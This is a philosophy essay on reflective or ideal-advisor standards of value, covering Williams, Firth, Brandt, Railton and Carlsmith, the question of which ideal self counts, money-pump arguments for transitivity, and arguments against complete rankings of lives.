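# From ideal reflection to action: how standards of what people would want under ideal conditions can rank outcomes and guide choice

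## What a reflective standard says and what it leaves open

People sometimes want things that turn out to be bad for them, often because they didn't know enough. Many philosophers have built a theory of value on that observation, holding that what is good, or what someone has reason to do, depends on what people would want or approve if they knew the facts and reasoned well. Such a view is a reflective standard. Some philosophers use one to explain moral rightness, and others to explain what makes a person's life go well for them. Some economists use one to decide which preferences should count when they assess a policy.

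The stock example comes from Bernard Williams's *Internal and external reasons* (1981). A man wants a gin and tonic and believes the bottle in front of him holds gin, but it holds petrol. Williams thought it very odd to say that the man has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it. In his view, the man mistakenly thinks he has one. If the man does drink it, his desire and his belief together explain why, and he acts rationally relative to that belief. But he would stop wanting to drink what is in the bottle as soon as he learned what it was. He would still want gin, and drinking petrol would not satisfy that desire.

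Correcting a false belief is the smallest step from a person's present wants to better ones. Williams allowed deliberation to do much more. Someone who imagines concretely what a hoped-for change would be like may lose the desire for it, and someone torn between two aims may see that she can pursue one now and the other next year. But deliberation has to start from something the person already cares about. Owen Wingrave, in a Henry James story, comes from a family of soldiers who press him to join the army, and he hates everything about military life. If no sound reasoning leads from his existing motives to enlisting, then on Williams's account he has no reason of the ordinary, motive-based sort to enlist. When an unknown fact bears only distantly on what someone is doing, Williams thought it more natural to say that the person *would* have a reason if he knew the fact than that he has one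 already.

Such views appeal partly because they fit two things most people believe about value. As Adler (2016) points out in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, people can be mistaken about what is good, yet judging something good tends to move them towards it. It is hard to see at first how one kind of fact could have both features, but facts about what an ideal version of me would want do. I can easily be wrong about those wants, and believing that a calm, well-informed version of me would want me to do something tends to make me want to do it.

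### The main versions

Idealisation turns an actual person into a hypothetical one, her ideal self, for example by giving her full information and removing her errors of reasoning. Theories differ over which changes to make and over what question to ask the ideal self.

Roderick Firth's 1952 version concerns morality. It holds that an act is right if and only if any ideal observer would approve of it. In Adler's summary, the observer knows every non-moral fact, has unlimited powers of imagination, and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but is otherwise a normal person. Yet Ben-Moshe reports in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* that Firth himself said any plausible description of such an observer would be in part a description of God.

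In a 1979 book, Richard Brandt stayed much closer to the actual person. He asked which of her desires would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, which does not require a therapist. As Sennett describes it in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, the person repeatedly confronts a desire with the relevant information, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Nothing else may influence her, whether an adviser's prestige, evaluative language, rewards, punishments or an artificially relaxed state of mind. A desire is rational if it would survive this process or arise from it, and irrational if it would not survive. Brandt proposed that philosophers could replace talk of what is good with talk of what people rationally desire. He accepted the surprising consequence that a desire is rational if it was learned so early and so firmly that no information can shift it.

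The economist John Harsanyi similarly distinguished a person's manifest preferences from her true ones. Her manifest preferences are those her behaviour reveals, including any that rest on factual mistakes, careless thinking or strong emotion. Her true preferences are the ones she would have if she had all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a frame of mind suited to rational choice. Harsanyi wanted to base a utilitarian ranking of social outcomes on these true preferences.

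Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), added a step that Brandt's test lacks. He imagines an actual person, A, given unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full knowledge of his own body, mind, history and circumstances, and calls this idealized version A+. Railton then asks what A+ would want A to want, or to seek, if A+ were to find himself in A's actual position, rather than what A+ wants for himself. The distinction matters because the two selves have different needs. A+ presumably does not want more information, since he already has all there is, but he may well want A to get some.

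Railton's example is a traveller called Lonnie, who feels wretched in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus, a better-informed version of Lonnie, knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, that milk would further upset his stomach, and that clear liquids would soon make him feel better and ease his homesickness. He also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find them. Lonnie-Plus might still want to drink clear liquids if he were in Lonnie's place. Clear liquids are then good for Lonnie, even though he doesn't want them. For Railton, a person's good is roughly "what he would want himself to seek if he knew what he were doing".

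An ideal advisor is an ideal self who says what the actual person should want or do in her actual situation. Norlin (1995), reviewing a critic of ideal advisor theories, puts this as a first-person question: what would my fully informed self have me pursue?

In 1994, Michael Smith applied the idea to reasons for action in general. On his account, someone has a reason to do something in certain circumstances if all fully rational agents would want her to do it in those circumstances. Fully rational agents have desires that are as informed, coherent and unified as possible. One may want to sail and another to garden, but Smith's account requires them to agree about what should be done in any given circumstances, which presumably include a person's tastes. He argued that they would agree.

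### Making something good, or showing that it is

Suppose every ideal observer would approve of keeping a certain promise. Kawall (2006) explains in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* that, for an ideal observer theorist, keeping the promise is right *because* the observers would approve. A moral realist, who thinks acts are right or wrong whatever anyone's attitudes, can agree that the observers would approve but hold that they would do so because keeping the promise is right. On this view, full information and impartiality make the observers good at recognizing what is right, so their approval is excellent evidence of it. Ben-Moshe defends a theory of the first kind, drawn from Adam Smith, but says he isn't trying to refute the realist.

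When ideal observers disagree, it matters whether their attitudes are evidence of what is right or make it right. If they are evidence, at least one observer is mistaken, and there is a further fact to look for. If they make things right, there is no such fact, and the theory needs a rule for reaching a verdict from conflicting attitudes.

Railton fits neither description neatly. He imagines someone who knows the laws of physics and all the relevant initial conditions of a uranium sample, and who puts the probability of a certain rate of decay at one fifth. The physics, not his judgment, makes the probability one fifth, and it also explains his judgment. Railton thinks Lonnie's case has the same structure. Facts about Lonnie's constitution, tastes and surroundings make it true that clear liquids are in his interest, and they explain what Lonnie-Plus wants for him. So A+'s wants are evidence,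 but they are evidence about A, including what he is disposed to like and to learn to like, and Railton's theory contains no good that is independent of what people are like.

These theories don't require anyone to imagine being omniscient before acting. Kawall stresses that an ideal observer theory describes what rightness consists in and leaves open how people should deliberate. To use the theory, people need only predict the observer's reactions reliably, much as a zoologist can predict what a bat will do without being able to echolocate. Kawall thinks that well-informed people of decent character can usually do this in ordinary cases, but he admits that they will go wrong in some complex ones.

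### One advisor or many

Whether milk is good for Lonnie depends only on Lonnie-Plus, while Firth makes moral rightness depend on all ideal observers. Adler calls an account "singleton" if it guarantees a single advisor and "multimember" if it doesn't. Some philosophers hold an account of each kind. Railton's account of a person's own good has one advisor, but for moral wrongness he asks what "we the people" would disapprove of if we had full information and equal concern for everyone affected.

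Brandt wavered between two definitions of "wrong". He first suggested that an act is morally wrong if it would violate any moral code that all fully rational persons would support for the agent's society. Then he noticed that fully rational persons might not all support the same code. In that case, he said, it might be better to define "wrong" by the code that *I* would support if I were fully rational, or that you would if you were. The second definition avoids the problem of disagreement, but it means the same act can be wrong relative to me and permissible relative to you.

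A single advisor's preferences determine which outcomes are better. When there are several advisors, it is natural to require that one outcome is better than another if they all prefer it, but this requirement leaves open how to rank outcomes when they disagree.

### Wants and beliefs

Most of the theories so far idealise a person to learn what they would want. One can also idealise a person to learn what they would believe, as Railton does in the uranium example. The two are easy to confuse because both involve imagining someone who thinks better than we do.

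In the earlier example of the man with the bottle, his fully informed self knows that it holds petrol and wants him to leave it alone. An ideal reasoner with only the drinker's own evidence would know just that the bottle has no label, is in a place where people usually keep gin, and has a faint odd smell. She might conclude that the chance of petrol is one in ten. Her answer is more useful to the drinker than his own guess, but it is only a probability. He can't learn from it how bad it would be to drink petrol or how much a gin and tonic is worth. Ideal Reflection, the principle that our comparative expectations should match what we expect an ideal reasoner with our evidence to expect, concerns this kind of reasoner, not a fully informed self.

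### Rankings and lotteries

Wanting and approving are attitudes to one thing at a time, but choosing means comparing several options, usually without knowing how they will turn out. Describing that comparison requires some vocabulary from decision theory.

An outcome is a complete way things could turn out, including everything that matters for evaluating it. "Lonnie drinks water" leaves out too much to be an outcome. "Lonnie drinks water, hates it, recovers by morning and catches his train" comes closer, and if his companion's ruined evening matters, the outcome includes that too.

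A ranking is an "at least as good as" relation that is reflexive and transitive. Reflexive means that everything is at least as good as itself. Transitive means, for example, that if water is at least as good for Lonnie as weak tea, and weak tea is at least as good for him as milk, then water is at least as good for him as milk.

Completeness is the extra assumption that, of any two options, either one is better or the two are equally good. Someone might rank all of Lonnie's drinks and still have no verdict on whether his life would go better as a monk or as a diplomat. That ranking is a good one, but incomplete. If neither life is better and the two are not equally good, they are incomparable. This differs from a tie, where the options have been compared and found equally good. Railton allows for ties, since A+ might find several sets of wants equally appealing, so that several options are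 joint best for A. Adler requires his ideal advisors' rankings to be transitive but not complete, because he thinks the case for permitting gaps in a rational person's ranking is much stronger than the case for permitting cycles.

A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Drinking from a bottle that holds gin with probability 0.9 and petrol with probability 0.1 is a lottery in this sense.

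Expected utility is one way to evaluate a lottery. Give each outcome a number, its utility, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Then multiply each utility by the probability of its outcome and add up the results:

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

Suppose a gin and tonic has utility 10, going without a drink 0, and drinking petrol −200. Drinking from the bottle then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−200) = −11, so the man should go without. If drinking petrol instead has utility −50, the expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, and he should drink. The order of the three outcomes is the same in both cases, with gin first, nothing second and petrol last. An ideal self who supplied only that order could not tell the man whether to drink.

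### Five open questions

A reflective standard, as stated by Firth, Railton and others, specifies whose verdict matters. Using it to make a choice requires answering five further questions.

1. Which ideal self counts? Brandt gives a person vivid information and leaves her stubborn cravings in place, while Firth's observer has to be disinterested and dispassionate as well as informed. These two will often want different things, and critics doubt that either has the authority its author claims for it.
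2. Does the ideal self rank outcomes? Lonnie-Plus has a view about water and milk. It doesn't follow that he has one about every pair of lives Lonnie might lead.
3. How do several ideal selves combine into one verdict? If half of a fully informed and impartial community would prefer one policy and half another, a definition that speaks of what "all" of them would want has nothing to say about which is better.
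4. How should one rank gambles? The bottle shows that an order of outcomes isn't enough. Even with utilities in hand, it takes a further argument to show that people should go by the expected sum.
5. What should someone do when she doesn't know the ideal verdict? Lonnie has no way of consulting Lonnie-Plus. He has a craving for milk, a rough idea of what usually helps an upset stomach, and a decision to make before the hotel bar closes.

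## Which ideal self counts

### Copying the ideal self or taking its advice

Philosophers call Railton's approach, on which a person follows her ideal self's advice, the advisor model. They distinguish it from the exemplar model, on which she does what that self would do. The two usually give the same answer, but Smith (1995), in *Internal Reasons*, adapted a case from Gary Watson in which they differ. A woman loses badly at squash and feels so humiliated that she wants to smash her opponent in the face with her racquet. A fully rational version of her would walk over and shake hands. If the actual player tried to do the same, she wouldn't be able to stop herself from hitting her opponent. As Tubert (2016) explains in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, an advisor who knew this would want her to leave the court and calm down.

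Shope (1978), in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*, named the underlying mistake the conditional fallacy. A philosopher commits it by analysing a fact about someone in terms of what would be true of that person under some condition, when meeting the condition would change the fact. Shope drew his examples from the theory of knowledge, including Firth's writings on it, and found the same mistake in John Rawls's definition of "good".

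*Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy* (Robertson 2003) explains how a simple reflective standard commits the conditional fallacy. Suppose someone has a reason to do something if and only if she would be motivated to do it if she were fully informed and fully rational. A student who doesn't know the date of a treaty has a reason to go to the library to look it up. But if she were fully informed, she would already know the date and have no motive to go, so the definition implies that she has no reason to go. It also implies that she has no reason to become more rational, because she would have no motive to do so if she were already fully rational.

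Like Railton's A+, an ideal advisor can know the date and still want the student to look it up. The advisor model can also handle an example from David Sobel, which Robertson discusses. In it, a food tastes so peculiar that anyone who has tried it is glad they did but never wants it again. The fully informed self has tasted it and has no reason to eat it, but she can recommend it to someone who hasn't. Sobel calls such reasons "fragile" because they disappear when the person becomes ideally informed.

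The advisor model still needs a way to determine which parts of a person's psychology the advisor must take as given. If Irina craves pickles, she has a reason to eat some, so the advisor shouldn't ignore the craving. But the advisor shouldn't defer to the drinker's desire for what is in the petrol bottle. Tubert separates the two cases by asking whether a desire depends on another desire through reasoning. I may want to take the number 5 bus only because I want to go to the beach and think the bus goes there. If it doesn't, the advisor can disregard my desire for the bus. But if my desire for a day at the beach rests on no further desire, she has to take it as given, along with what I am capable of doing. This test handles the petrol case well but is less helpful for people whose basic desires conflict, who may need an ideal self the most.

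Tubert quotes a different worry from Robert Johnson. An advisor can want the player to leave the court without anyone wanting to leave it, so the advisor model seems to lose the link between reasons and motives that made these theories attractive. Tubert replies that a reason only has to be capable of moving the person, and that an advisor who considers what the player wants and can do will recommend only things that could move her. Similarly, Robertson says that a student who notices her own ignorance can go to the library because of it.

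I think these replies succeed, but Tubert's has a drawback. If the squash player really can't shake hands peacefully, on Tubert's view she has no reason to, while many people would say she has a reason she can't act on. It also follows that the advisor's ranking of actions depends on the player's temper, though the advisor's ranking of outcomes needn't, since a handshake is still a better end to the match than hitting the opponent in the face with a racquet.

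### Why idealise at all?

In 2005, David Enoch asked why anyone who holds a reflective standard should idealise at all. In most subjects, we idealise to get more accurate judgments. If I want to know the time, I ask someone with good eyesight and a working watch because she is more likely to get it right. A moral realist can defend ideal observers in the same way, but someone who thinks the observers' attitudes *make* things good can't. Enoch suspected that such theorists idealise only to escape embarrassing results, such as that someone who mistakes petrol for gin has a reason to drink it.

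Sobel replied that a subjectivist, someone who thinks a person's attitudes determine what is good for her, can have her own reason for favoring informed attitudes. The attitudes that matter are those toward things as they really are, and people need information to form them. Someone who longs to be a famous athlete may be picturing a life of applause, without the dull training or the dread before each match. Her attitude to the real life is a better guide to what would suit her than her attitude to the imaginary one, and a subjectivist can explain why without appealing to an independent fact about value.

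This seems right to me, but it only justifies informing people, not making them calmer, kinder or more consistent, and most theories also include some of those changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) lists conditions that different authors have proposed, including full information, Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy, vivid awareness of everything relevant, faultless deliberation from existing motives, practical rationality and ideal virtue. A theorist who goes beyond information has to explain why she chose one of these over the others.

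### Three ways to pick an idealisation

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that anyone can give a satisfying explanation of which ideal self counts. Some changes to a person clearly shouldn't count, such as a blow to the head or brainwashing that leaves them valuing nothing but bricks. A realist can reject those changes because they lead away from the truth. Someone who thinks that the endpoint of reflection determines the truth can't reject them on that ground, because if reflection settled on maximising bricks, that would be the right answer.

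Deciding which ideal self counts would be easy if people were like a robot with its goal written in one part of its program. Engineers could make the robot better informed without changing the goal. But they could also read the goal directly, so they wouldn't need to idealise the robot to learn it. Human wants, habits and beliefs are too tangled to separate this way, and idealising is meant to get a coherent set of values out of them.

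Two of his cases are useful tests. In one, a version of Joe has full information, which requires a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines that perform a computation he can't explain to the actual Joe. He says it's a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. The actual Joe could create a world of happy puppies instead, but galaxy Joe warns him that this would be a terrible mistake. Either galaxy Joe sees something precious that Joe can't, or he has become alien to Joe.

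In the other case, an altruist with an ordinary brain learns that a certain novel turns its readers into egoists, and that it would do the same to her. The novel contains no falsehoods or bad logic. She now thinks that reading it would corrupt her, but after reading it she would think that it had shown her the truth.

A theory has to specify the right idealisation to determine whether a person should read a given text on the way to becoming her ideal self. It could base that choice of idealisation on the facts alone, on her actual attitudes, or on the attitudes she would have once idealised.

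Full information is the best candidate for an idealisation determined by the facts alone. If there are no independent truths about value, a person who knows all the facts has nothing left to learn. But she may still be torn between two ultimate aims. If knowing some facts doesn't settle which to put first, it's hard to see how knowing all of them could. Her final values may also depend on the order in which she learns things. If our altruist reads the novel early, she may read everything else as an egoist, but if she reads it after many years of caring for others, it may not move her. She ends up with the same information either way, and nothing in that information makes one order correct.

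A fully informed self also seems to have less authority the stranger its mind becomes. If someone expanded a dog's mind until it knew everything, it would be odd for the owner to ask that mind whether to put the original dog down. It isn't obvious why galaxy Joe, a similarly expanded version of Joe, should have more authority over Joe than the expanded mind has over the dog.

One could add further conditions, such as empathy or a calm mood, but the facts give no reason to prefer a calm mood to a passionate one. They also don't determine how much weight to give simple principles when these clash with intuitions about cases. In science, simplicity might deserve weight because the truth is often simple, but that argument fails where there is no independent truth. Even a proposal to let thousands of copies of a person debate and vote requires somebody to choose a voting rule. Adding such conditions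 makes the theory more arbitrary, even though it defines the ideal self more precisely.

Perhaps the person's actual attitudes can determine which idealisation counts. If the altruist trusts calm argument and distrusts the novel, her idealisation can leave the novel out. But people have conflicting views about how to reflect, just as they have other conflicting values. Appealing to those views then doesn't settle which idealisation to use, just as telling a group to vote in the best way doesn't help if its members disagree about how to vote.

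It's also unclear why a person's attitudes about reflection should overrule her other attitudes. Someone may want a colleague to suffer and also want to be rid of that desire. Most people side with the wish to be rid of it, but both are desires, and a subjectivist needs to explain why one should govern the other. Consistency raises the same difficulty. Carlsmith observes that ethicists treat it as a constraint that other values can't outweigh. But if someone's only reason to be consistent is that she happens to like consistency, we would expect her to weigh it against the other things she likes.

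I think the most serious problem for this approach is that if a person's present views fix the procedure, she can't be wrong about it. Yet people do go wrong about it, and some would choose a procedure that shuts out evidence and locks in their current beliefs. And if someone discovers that her favourite method of reflection would make her give up something she loves, she can reasonably start to doubt the method.

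Saying that such people would choose differently if they were more idealised makes the account circular, because it needs the right idealisation in order to find the right idealisation. Requiring only that the self who emerges endorse the process that made her is too weak a test, because that endorsement is easy to produce. The novel's reader endorses having read the novel, and a skilled brainwasher could turn someone into a devotee of paperclips who regards the brainwashing as the best thing that ever happened to her.

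Checking each step more carefully only postpones the problem of where to stop. Suppose that what is good for Joe is whatever ten copies of him would want after a thousand years of thought, with ten more copies checking each step. A hundred copies might catch a mistake that ten had missed, and a million years might be better than a thousand. In everyday deliberation one can stop when the answer is good enough, but here the process is supposed to *define* a good answer, so any stopping point looks arbitrary.

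### Greenie and her many ideal selves

A less exotic example shows how much can depend on which ideal self counts. Greenie wants the things most people want, such as health, friends and interesting work, and she also cares very strongly about protecting the environment. Several lives would suit her about equally well. She could be a marine biologist, a climate scientist in New York or an investment banker in Brussels who funds green technology. She might also thrive as a violent eco-terrorist, with close comrades and an overwhelming sense of purpose.

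A philosopher who believes in objective values can rule out the last of these because it is wrong to kill people and blow things up. If ideal attitudes alone determine Greenie's reasons, that objection applies only if some ideal version of her shares it. Subjectivists may therefore face more indeterminacy than their opponents, although people often expect the reverse.

Idealisation also increases the number of options. It removes desires that rest on mistakes, but it gives people reasons to do things they have never considered. If I had never heard of kiwi fruit but would love it, I would presumably have some reason to try it. By the same reasoning, Greenie has reasons to live lives she hasn't yet thought of.

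If one ideal Greenie can grasp all these lives and finds several equally attractive, her advice doesn't settle which to pursue. But there may be no single standpoint that can take them all in, which would also raise the question of whether an ideal self can compare whole lives. Greenie would then have several ideal selves, each with its own view of what is good for her. The banker and the biologist might get along, but the terrorist would despise them both and horrify them.

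A subjectivist could favour the ideal self who stays closest to the actual Greenie. But closeness is hard to measure. One self might preserve more of her desires while another preserves her strongest ones. It's also unclear why closeness should confer authority, since we idealise because the actual Greenie's desires may be mistaken. Greenie could also let her ideal selves vote, which raises the usual questions about how to combine conflicting preferences. Even if she could work out the result, it might fail to motivate her, particularly if her ideal selves had voted the same way for incompatible reasons.

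A more appealing proposal treats the ideal self as a trustee. Greenie should do what her chosen ideal self would want her to do, where the chosen one is the self she would pick if she could survey them all. She appoints the trustee, but the trustee doesn't just follow her present wishes. People already do something similar when they pick a role model, or turn down a job because they dislike the person they would have to become to succeed in it.

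Although we idealise Greenie because she is confused, she can still make the final choice herself. Every candidate is already informed and coherent, so she can't appoint an incompetent one. She can also change her mind without making the theory empty. If she commits herself to the biologist's life and later switches, the self she switches to must be an ideal version of who she is by then, one that takes into account her earlier commitment and the downsides of switching.

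I'm less sure that the proposal solves the original problem. It works only if there is a fact about which ideal self Greenie would choose. If she would pick the scientist after a good breakfast but the terrorist after an infuriating news report, it is still indeterminate which ideal self counts. If she would consistently choose the terrorist, the theory supports terrorism.

### Four replies

A defender of reflective standards can hope that every idealisation leads to the same attitudes, so that the choice between them makes no difference. Smith expects all fully rational agents to agree, but Richard Joyce, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, thinks that where people end up depends on where they started. To settle what is good for Greenie, only the different idealisations of *Greenie* need to agree. That is a more modest hope, but ordinary life gives it little support. Someone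 who falls in love with a doctor may move to a new city, take up her partner's favourite philosophers and come to value things she would otherwise never have noticed. Longer reflection might remove the effects of such accidents, though I know of no good argument that it must. If it does, one set of ideal attitudes remains, and those attitudes give a single ranking to the extent that they rank outcomes at all.

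Another response is to tolerate the vagueness. There are bald people even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs a bald person may have. Greenie's ideal selves disagree about a great deal, but presumably they all prefer a clean river to a poisoned one. Their agreement supports a partial ranking that rules out some obvious mistakes but leaves many important pairs unranked, including banker and biologist. Filling the gaps with what *most* of them prefer would require a way of counting ideal selves, and it is hard to see what would make one count correct, since each small change in what Greenie reads first could add another version of her.

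A more practical approach is to idealise in small steps, with each self approving the next. If I'm exhausted and frightened, I can trust a rested and safe version of myself to judge better than I do, including about what to change next. She might spend a year reading and talking to people who disagree with her, then decide what to do next. This is sensible, and it means my current self doesn't have to judge galaxy Joe.

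The method works best while there are obvious faults to fix. After that, the later selves face the same hard questions about what counts as an improvement, and even the early steps can shift the balance between conflicting desires. Each self may also approve of the next even though the first would be appalled by the last, so a thousand approved steps could still end in the mirrored machines. Small steps therefore produce a series of rankings, none of them final. A later ranking deserves more trust than an earlier one as long as the steps correct clear faults.

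The remaining reply is to treat the choice of ideal self as one's own decision. Suppose I believe that I should do whatever I would do if I were fully informed, and then I become fully informed. My belief can no longer help me decide, because it now implies that I should do whatever I'm going to do. At some point I have to choose without trying to match the choice of a still better self. Carlsmith goes further than the trusteeship proposal by allowing a person to reject an ideal self even if every idealisation leads to it. If he learned that reflection would turn him into Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, he could treat that as an alarming fact about himself and decline to follow that self.

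I find this more convincing than the hope that some procedure will make the choice for people. On this view, once someone adopts an ideal self, she takes on that self's ranking, even if it is incomplete. She can still be wrong about how to achieve what that self values, as the man with the petrol is, but nothing in the theory makes it a mistake for her to adopt that ranking. The altruist who refuses to open the novel and the egoist who is glad to have read it have different rankings, and neither is wrong by her own standard.

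## Whether an ideal self ranks outcomes

To get a ranking of outcomes from a chosen ideal self, one must assume that its preferences are transitive and that they concern outcomes, not only acts. If the ranking is to cover every pair of outcomes, one must also assume that the preferences are complete. The arguments for and against these three assumptions have little in common.

### Forbidden acts

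Firth's observers approve of acts, and Smith's rational agents want people to do things. These attitudes may not give us a ranking of outcomes. We could call one outcome better than another if the ideal self would rather people brought it about, but many people think some acts are wrong even when they would prevent something worse, and full information and careful reasoning would not obviously remove that conviction.

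Imagine six people, each with one potential victim. If Ann murders hers, none of the others will kill anyone. If she refuses, the other five will each commit a murder. Ann's ideal self tells her to refuse. In a second version, Ben has the choice, and his ideal self gives him the same advice.

No ranking shared by everyone can support both pieces of advice and also count extra murders as making things worse. If Ann should refuse because the result is better, then "everyone but Ann kills" is better than "only Ann kills". By the same reasoning, "everyone but Ben kills" is better than "only Ben kills". Yet "everyone but Ben kills" contains Ann's murder and four more, so it must be worse than "only Ann kills". And "everyone but Ann kills" contains Ben's murder and four more, so it must be worse than "only Ben kills". Writing > for "is better than", the ranking goes in a circle:

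only Ann kills > everyone but Ben kills > only Ben kills > everyone but Ann kills > only Ann kills

The usual reply is to count the act as part of the outcome. An outcome includes everything that matters for evaluating it, so it can include who killed whom. Ann can then rank "I commit a murder" below "five other people each commit one", and Ben can do the same from his own position. Neither ranking contains a cycle, because neither has to support both refusals.

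This works, but Ann and Ben no longer share a ranking. When Ann has the choice, her ranking puts five murders by others above one by her, while Ben's puts her single murder above the five. Each outcome is better relative to one of them, and there is no answer to which is simply better. The ranking may also have to take account of when the murders happen. If Ann will commit five murders next year unless she commits one today, and her ideal self still tells her not to, then it must rank her murdering someone *now* below her murdering five people later.

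The reply also makes the assumption much less informative. If any verdict about acts can become a ranking of outcomes once the outcomes are described in enough detail, then we learn almost nothing from being told that an ideal self has such a ranking. Ann's ideal self ranks her murder low because it considers murder forbidden, so the ranking doesn't explain why it is forbidden.

A theorist who wants a shared ranking can instead treat the prohibition as separate from it. Ann's ideal self could agree with everyone else that one murder is a better outcome than five and still tell her not to kill to bring about the better outcome. The ranking alone would then no longer determine what she should do. That seems acceptable, since the theorist would otherwise have to give up the shared ranking or deny that any informed and rational person could refuse as Ann does.

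### Going round in circles

The philosopher John Broome invented a man called Maurice who is planning a holiday. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. He prefers Rome to mountaineering in the Alps, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers the Alps to staying at home, because he thinks staying would be cowardly when he could go climbing. His preferences form a cycle, which transitivity rules out.

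The money pump is an argument that such preferences are irrational. Suppose Maurice has a ticket to Rome, and a travel agent offers to cancel it for €1. He would rather pay €1 and stay at home than go to Rome, so he accepts. The agent then offers him a ticket to the Alps for another €1, and he pays again. Finally, she offers to exchange that ticket for one to Rome for €1 more. Maurice accepts and ends up with the ticket he started with, €3 poorer. He preferred each trade to refusing it, but he could have kept his ticket and his money by refusing them all.

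If Maurice's ideal self had this cycle of preferences, a person who followed its advice one trade at a time would pay €3 for nothing. The advice therefore seems bad, but there are several objections to this argument.

One is that Maurice might know all three offers in advance, and know that the agent will leave as soon as he refuses one. He could then work backwards. If he held the Alps ticket, he would swap it for Rome, so buying it would leave him in Rome, €3 down. He would rather stay at home, €1 down. He would therefore pay to cancel Rome, refuse the Alps ticket and stay at home, which he prefers to Rome.

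Defenders of the argument have answered with a different series of offers, in which foresight makes things worse. Maurice now starts at home with no ticket. The agent says that for €1 she will go away. If he doesn't pay, she will offer him a free trip to Rome, and if he declines that, a free trip to the Alps. Maurice knows he would accept the Alps if offered, so he would accept Rome to avoid the Alps. But he would rather pay €1 to stay at home than go to Rome, so he pays, even though he could have stayed at home for nothing by declining every offer.

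Maurice might escape this too by resolving at the start to decline every offer and sticking to it. He would then have to turn down the Alps when he prefers going. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational person can do that, so the argument depends on a view about planning as well as on his preferences.

Another objection is that Maurice's preferences don't really form a cycle. Staying at home after turning down the Alps may feel different to him from staying at home when nobody has offered him the Alps. If these count as different outcomes, his preferences are transitive. He ranks an undisturbed holiday at home first, then Rome, then the Alps, and a holiday at home spent feeling like a coward last. The €1 he pays the agent then buys something he wants. Fumagalli (2025) points out in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* that describing the options more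 precisely can accommodate various apparent violations of consistency.

But if any difference between two situations can make them different outcomes, nobody's preferences could be intransitive. Broome's solution was to count outcomes as different only when it is rational to prefer one to the other. This is awkward for someone who thinks that ideal preferences determine what is good, because she needs a standard of reasonable preference before she can say whether the ideal self is consistent. She may be able to supply a modest one, since feeling like a coward plausibly makes a difference to someone's holiday, while the colour of the travel agent's shoes doesn't.

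People also object that real travel agents don't behave like this, and that being easy to exploit is different from being irrational. The objection is fair, but an ideal self with cyclical preferences is no help even when nobody is trying to exploit the person choosing. If Maurice can choose among all three holidays, his ideal self prefers some alternative to each of them. Anyone who wants an ideal self to guide choice therefore has a reason to require transitivity here, whatever she thinks of the money pump.

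### A small pay rise

Completeness is harder to defend. Greenie, the environmentalist, could flourish in several careers. Suppose her ideal self has studied her possible lives as a marine biologist and as an investment banker and prefers neither. The two lives might be equally good for her, but the small-improvement argument is meant to show that they need not be. The test is whether her ideal self would prefer banking if it paid €500 a year more.

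1. Neither biology nor banking at the original salary is better for Greenie than the other.
2. Banking at the higher salary is better for her than banking at the original salary.
3. Banking at the higher salary is not better for her than biology.
4. If biology and banking at the original salary were equally good, anything better than banking at that salary would also be better than biology.
5. So the two are not equally good. As neither is better, they are incomparable.

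The fourth premise follows from transitivity. Any improvement to one option breaks a real tie. Someone who doesn't care which of two €10 notes she gets will care once one of them comes with an extra cent. Greenie's ideal self doesn't face a real tie, because €500 a year leaves her as undecided as before.

The argument is stronger against a reflective standard than against moral realism, provided the ideal self really would be undecided. One objection to the argument is that one career may be better even though Greenie can't tell which. This is often true of ordinary people, and if realism is right, it could be true even of an ideal self. But if the ideal self's preferences make a career better for Greenie, and the ideal self knows everything relevant and still has no preference, there is no further fact for her to have missed.

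The phrase "better for Greenie" may also be vague, so that it is neither true nor false that biology is better. Anyone who takes this view will reject the first premise as too definite. She still can't say that the ideal self has a complete ranking, because the ranking gives no definite answer for some pairs of careers.

### Can anyone hold two lives in view?

Greenie's ideal self, as just described, has surveyed both careers and come to no conclusion. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, raises a more basic difficulty. She asks how someone choosing between a secular and a religious life, or between the arts and business, is supposed to compare the loves, hates, pains and pleasures of the different people she would become. Rosati thinks no single standpoint could do it. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*,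 gives a compact version of the argument, which she shares with Sobel:

1. A fully informed self has to know how events would seem to her in each of the lives she could lead.
2. To know that, she has to experience the events as she would in each of those lives.
3. To decide which way of experiencing them is best, she has to compare the experiences, and so occupy all the points of view at once.
4. Some of the points of view conflict, and experiencing an event from one of them rules out experiencing it from another.
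5. So nobody can be fully informed in the way the theory requires.

Norlin describes a contrast that helps explain Rosati's argument. Someone who picks licorice ice cream over peach has the same tastes afterwards. But someone choosing between a life devoted to understanding other people and one spent stubbornly oblivious to them has to decide whether to develop certain sensibilities or let them fade. A normal person must already be a certain sort of person to appreciate either life fully. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she would have no personality of her own with which to prefer one.

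Shemmer thinks the argument succeeds against the view as stated. Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that trying to imagine such an advisor leads to vexing problems, not that such an advisor is impossible. He also points out that the argument applies only to an advisor who knows everything about the options. A theory that requires the advisor to know only as much as the person is *capable* of knowing could avoid it.

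Bykvist describes a simpler case in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*. You are considering marriage, and you know that if you marry you will prefer being single, and if you stay single you will prefer being married. Even if you knew everything about both lives, you could still have two standards that recommend opposite choices. An ideal self who adopts the preferences of whichever life she considers would have no fixed standard for comparing them.

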